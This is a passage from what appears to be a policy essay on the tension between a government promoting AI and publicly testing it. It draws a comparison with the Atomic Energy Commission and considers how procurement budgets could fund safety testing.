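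The government also promotes AI. The White House, for example, pledged $5 billion for AI in research. Officials who hope AI will bring economic growth or an advantage over China may not want a public agency to publish alarming test results. Nobody in government had a similar reason to play down asteroids. The closest precedent is civilian nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated.

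Promoting AI can also help safety budgets. A government that plans to use AI in hospitals, research and the military needs to know whether the systems work, and it can pay for tests as part of those programs. Officials could then defend the testing money as support for American AI, a justification that may last longer than public alarm. But the agencies buying the systems might test mainly for what they need, such as accuracy and protection against hackers, and leave tests for loss of control to the much smaller center.
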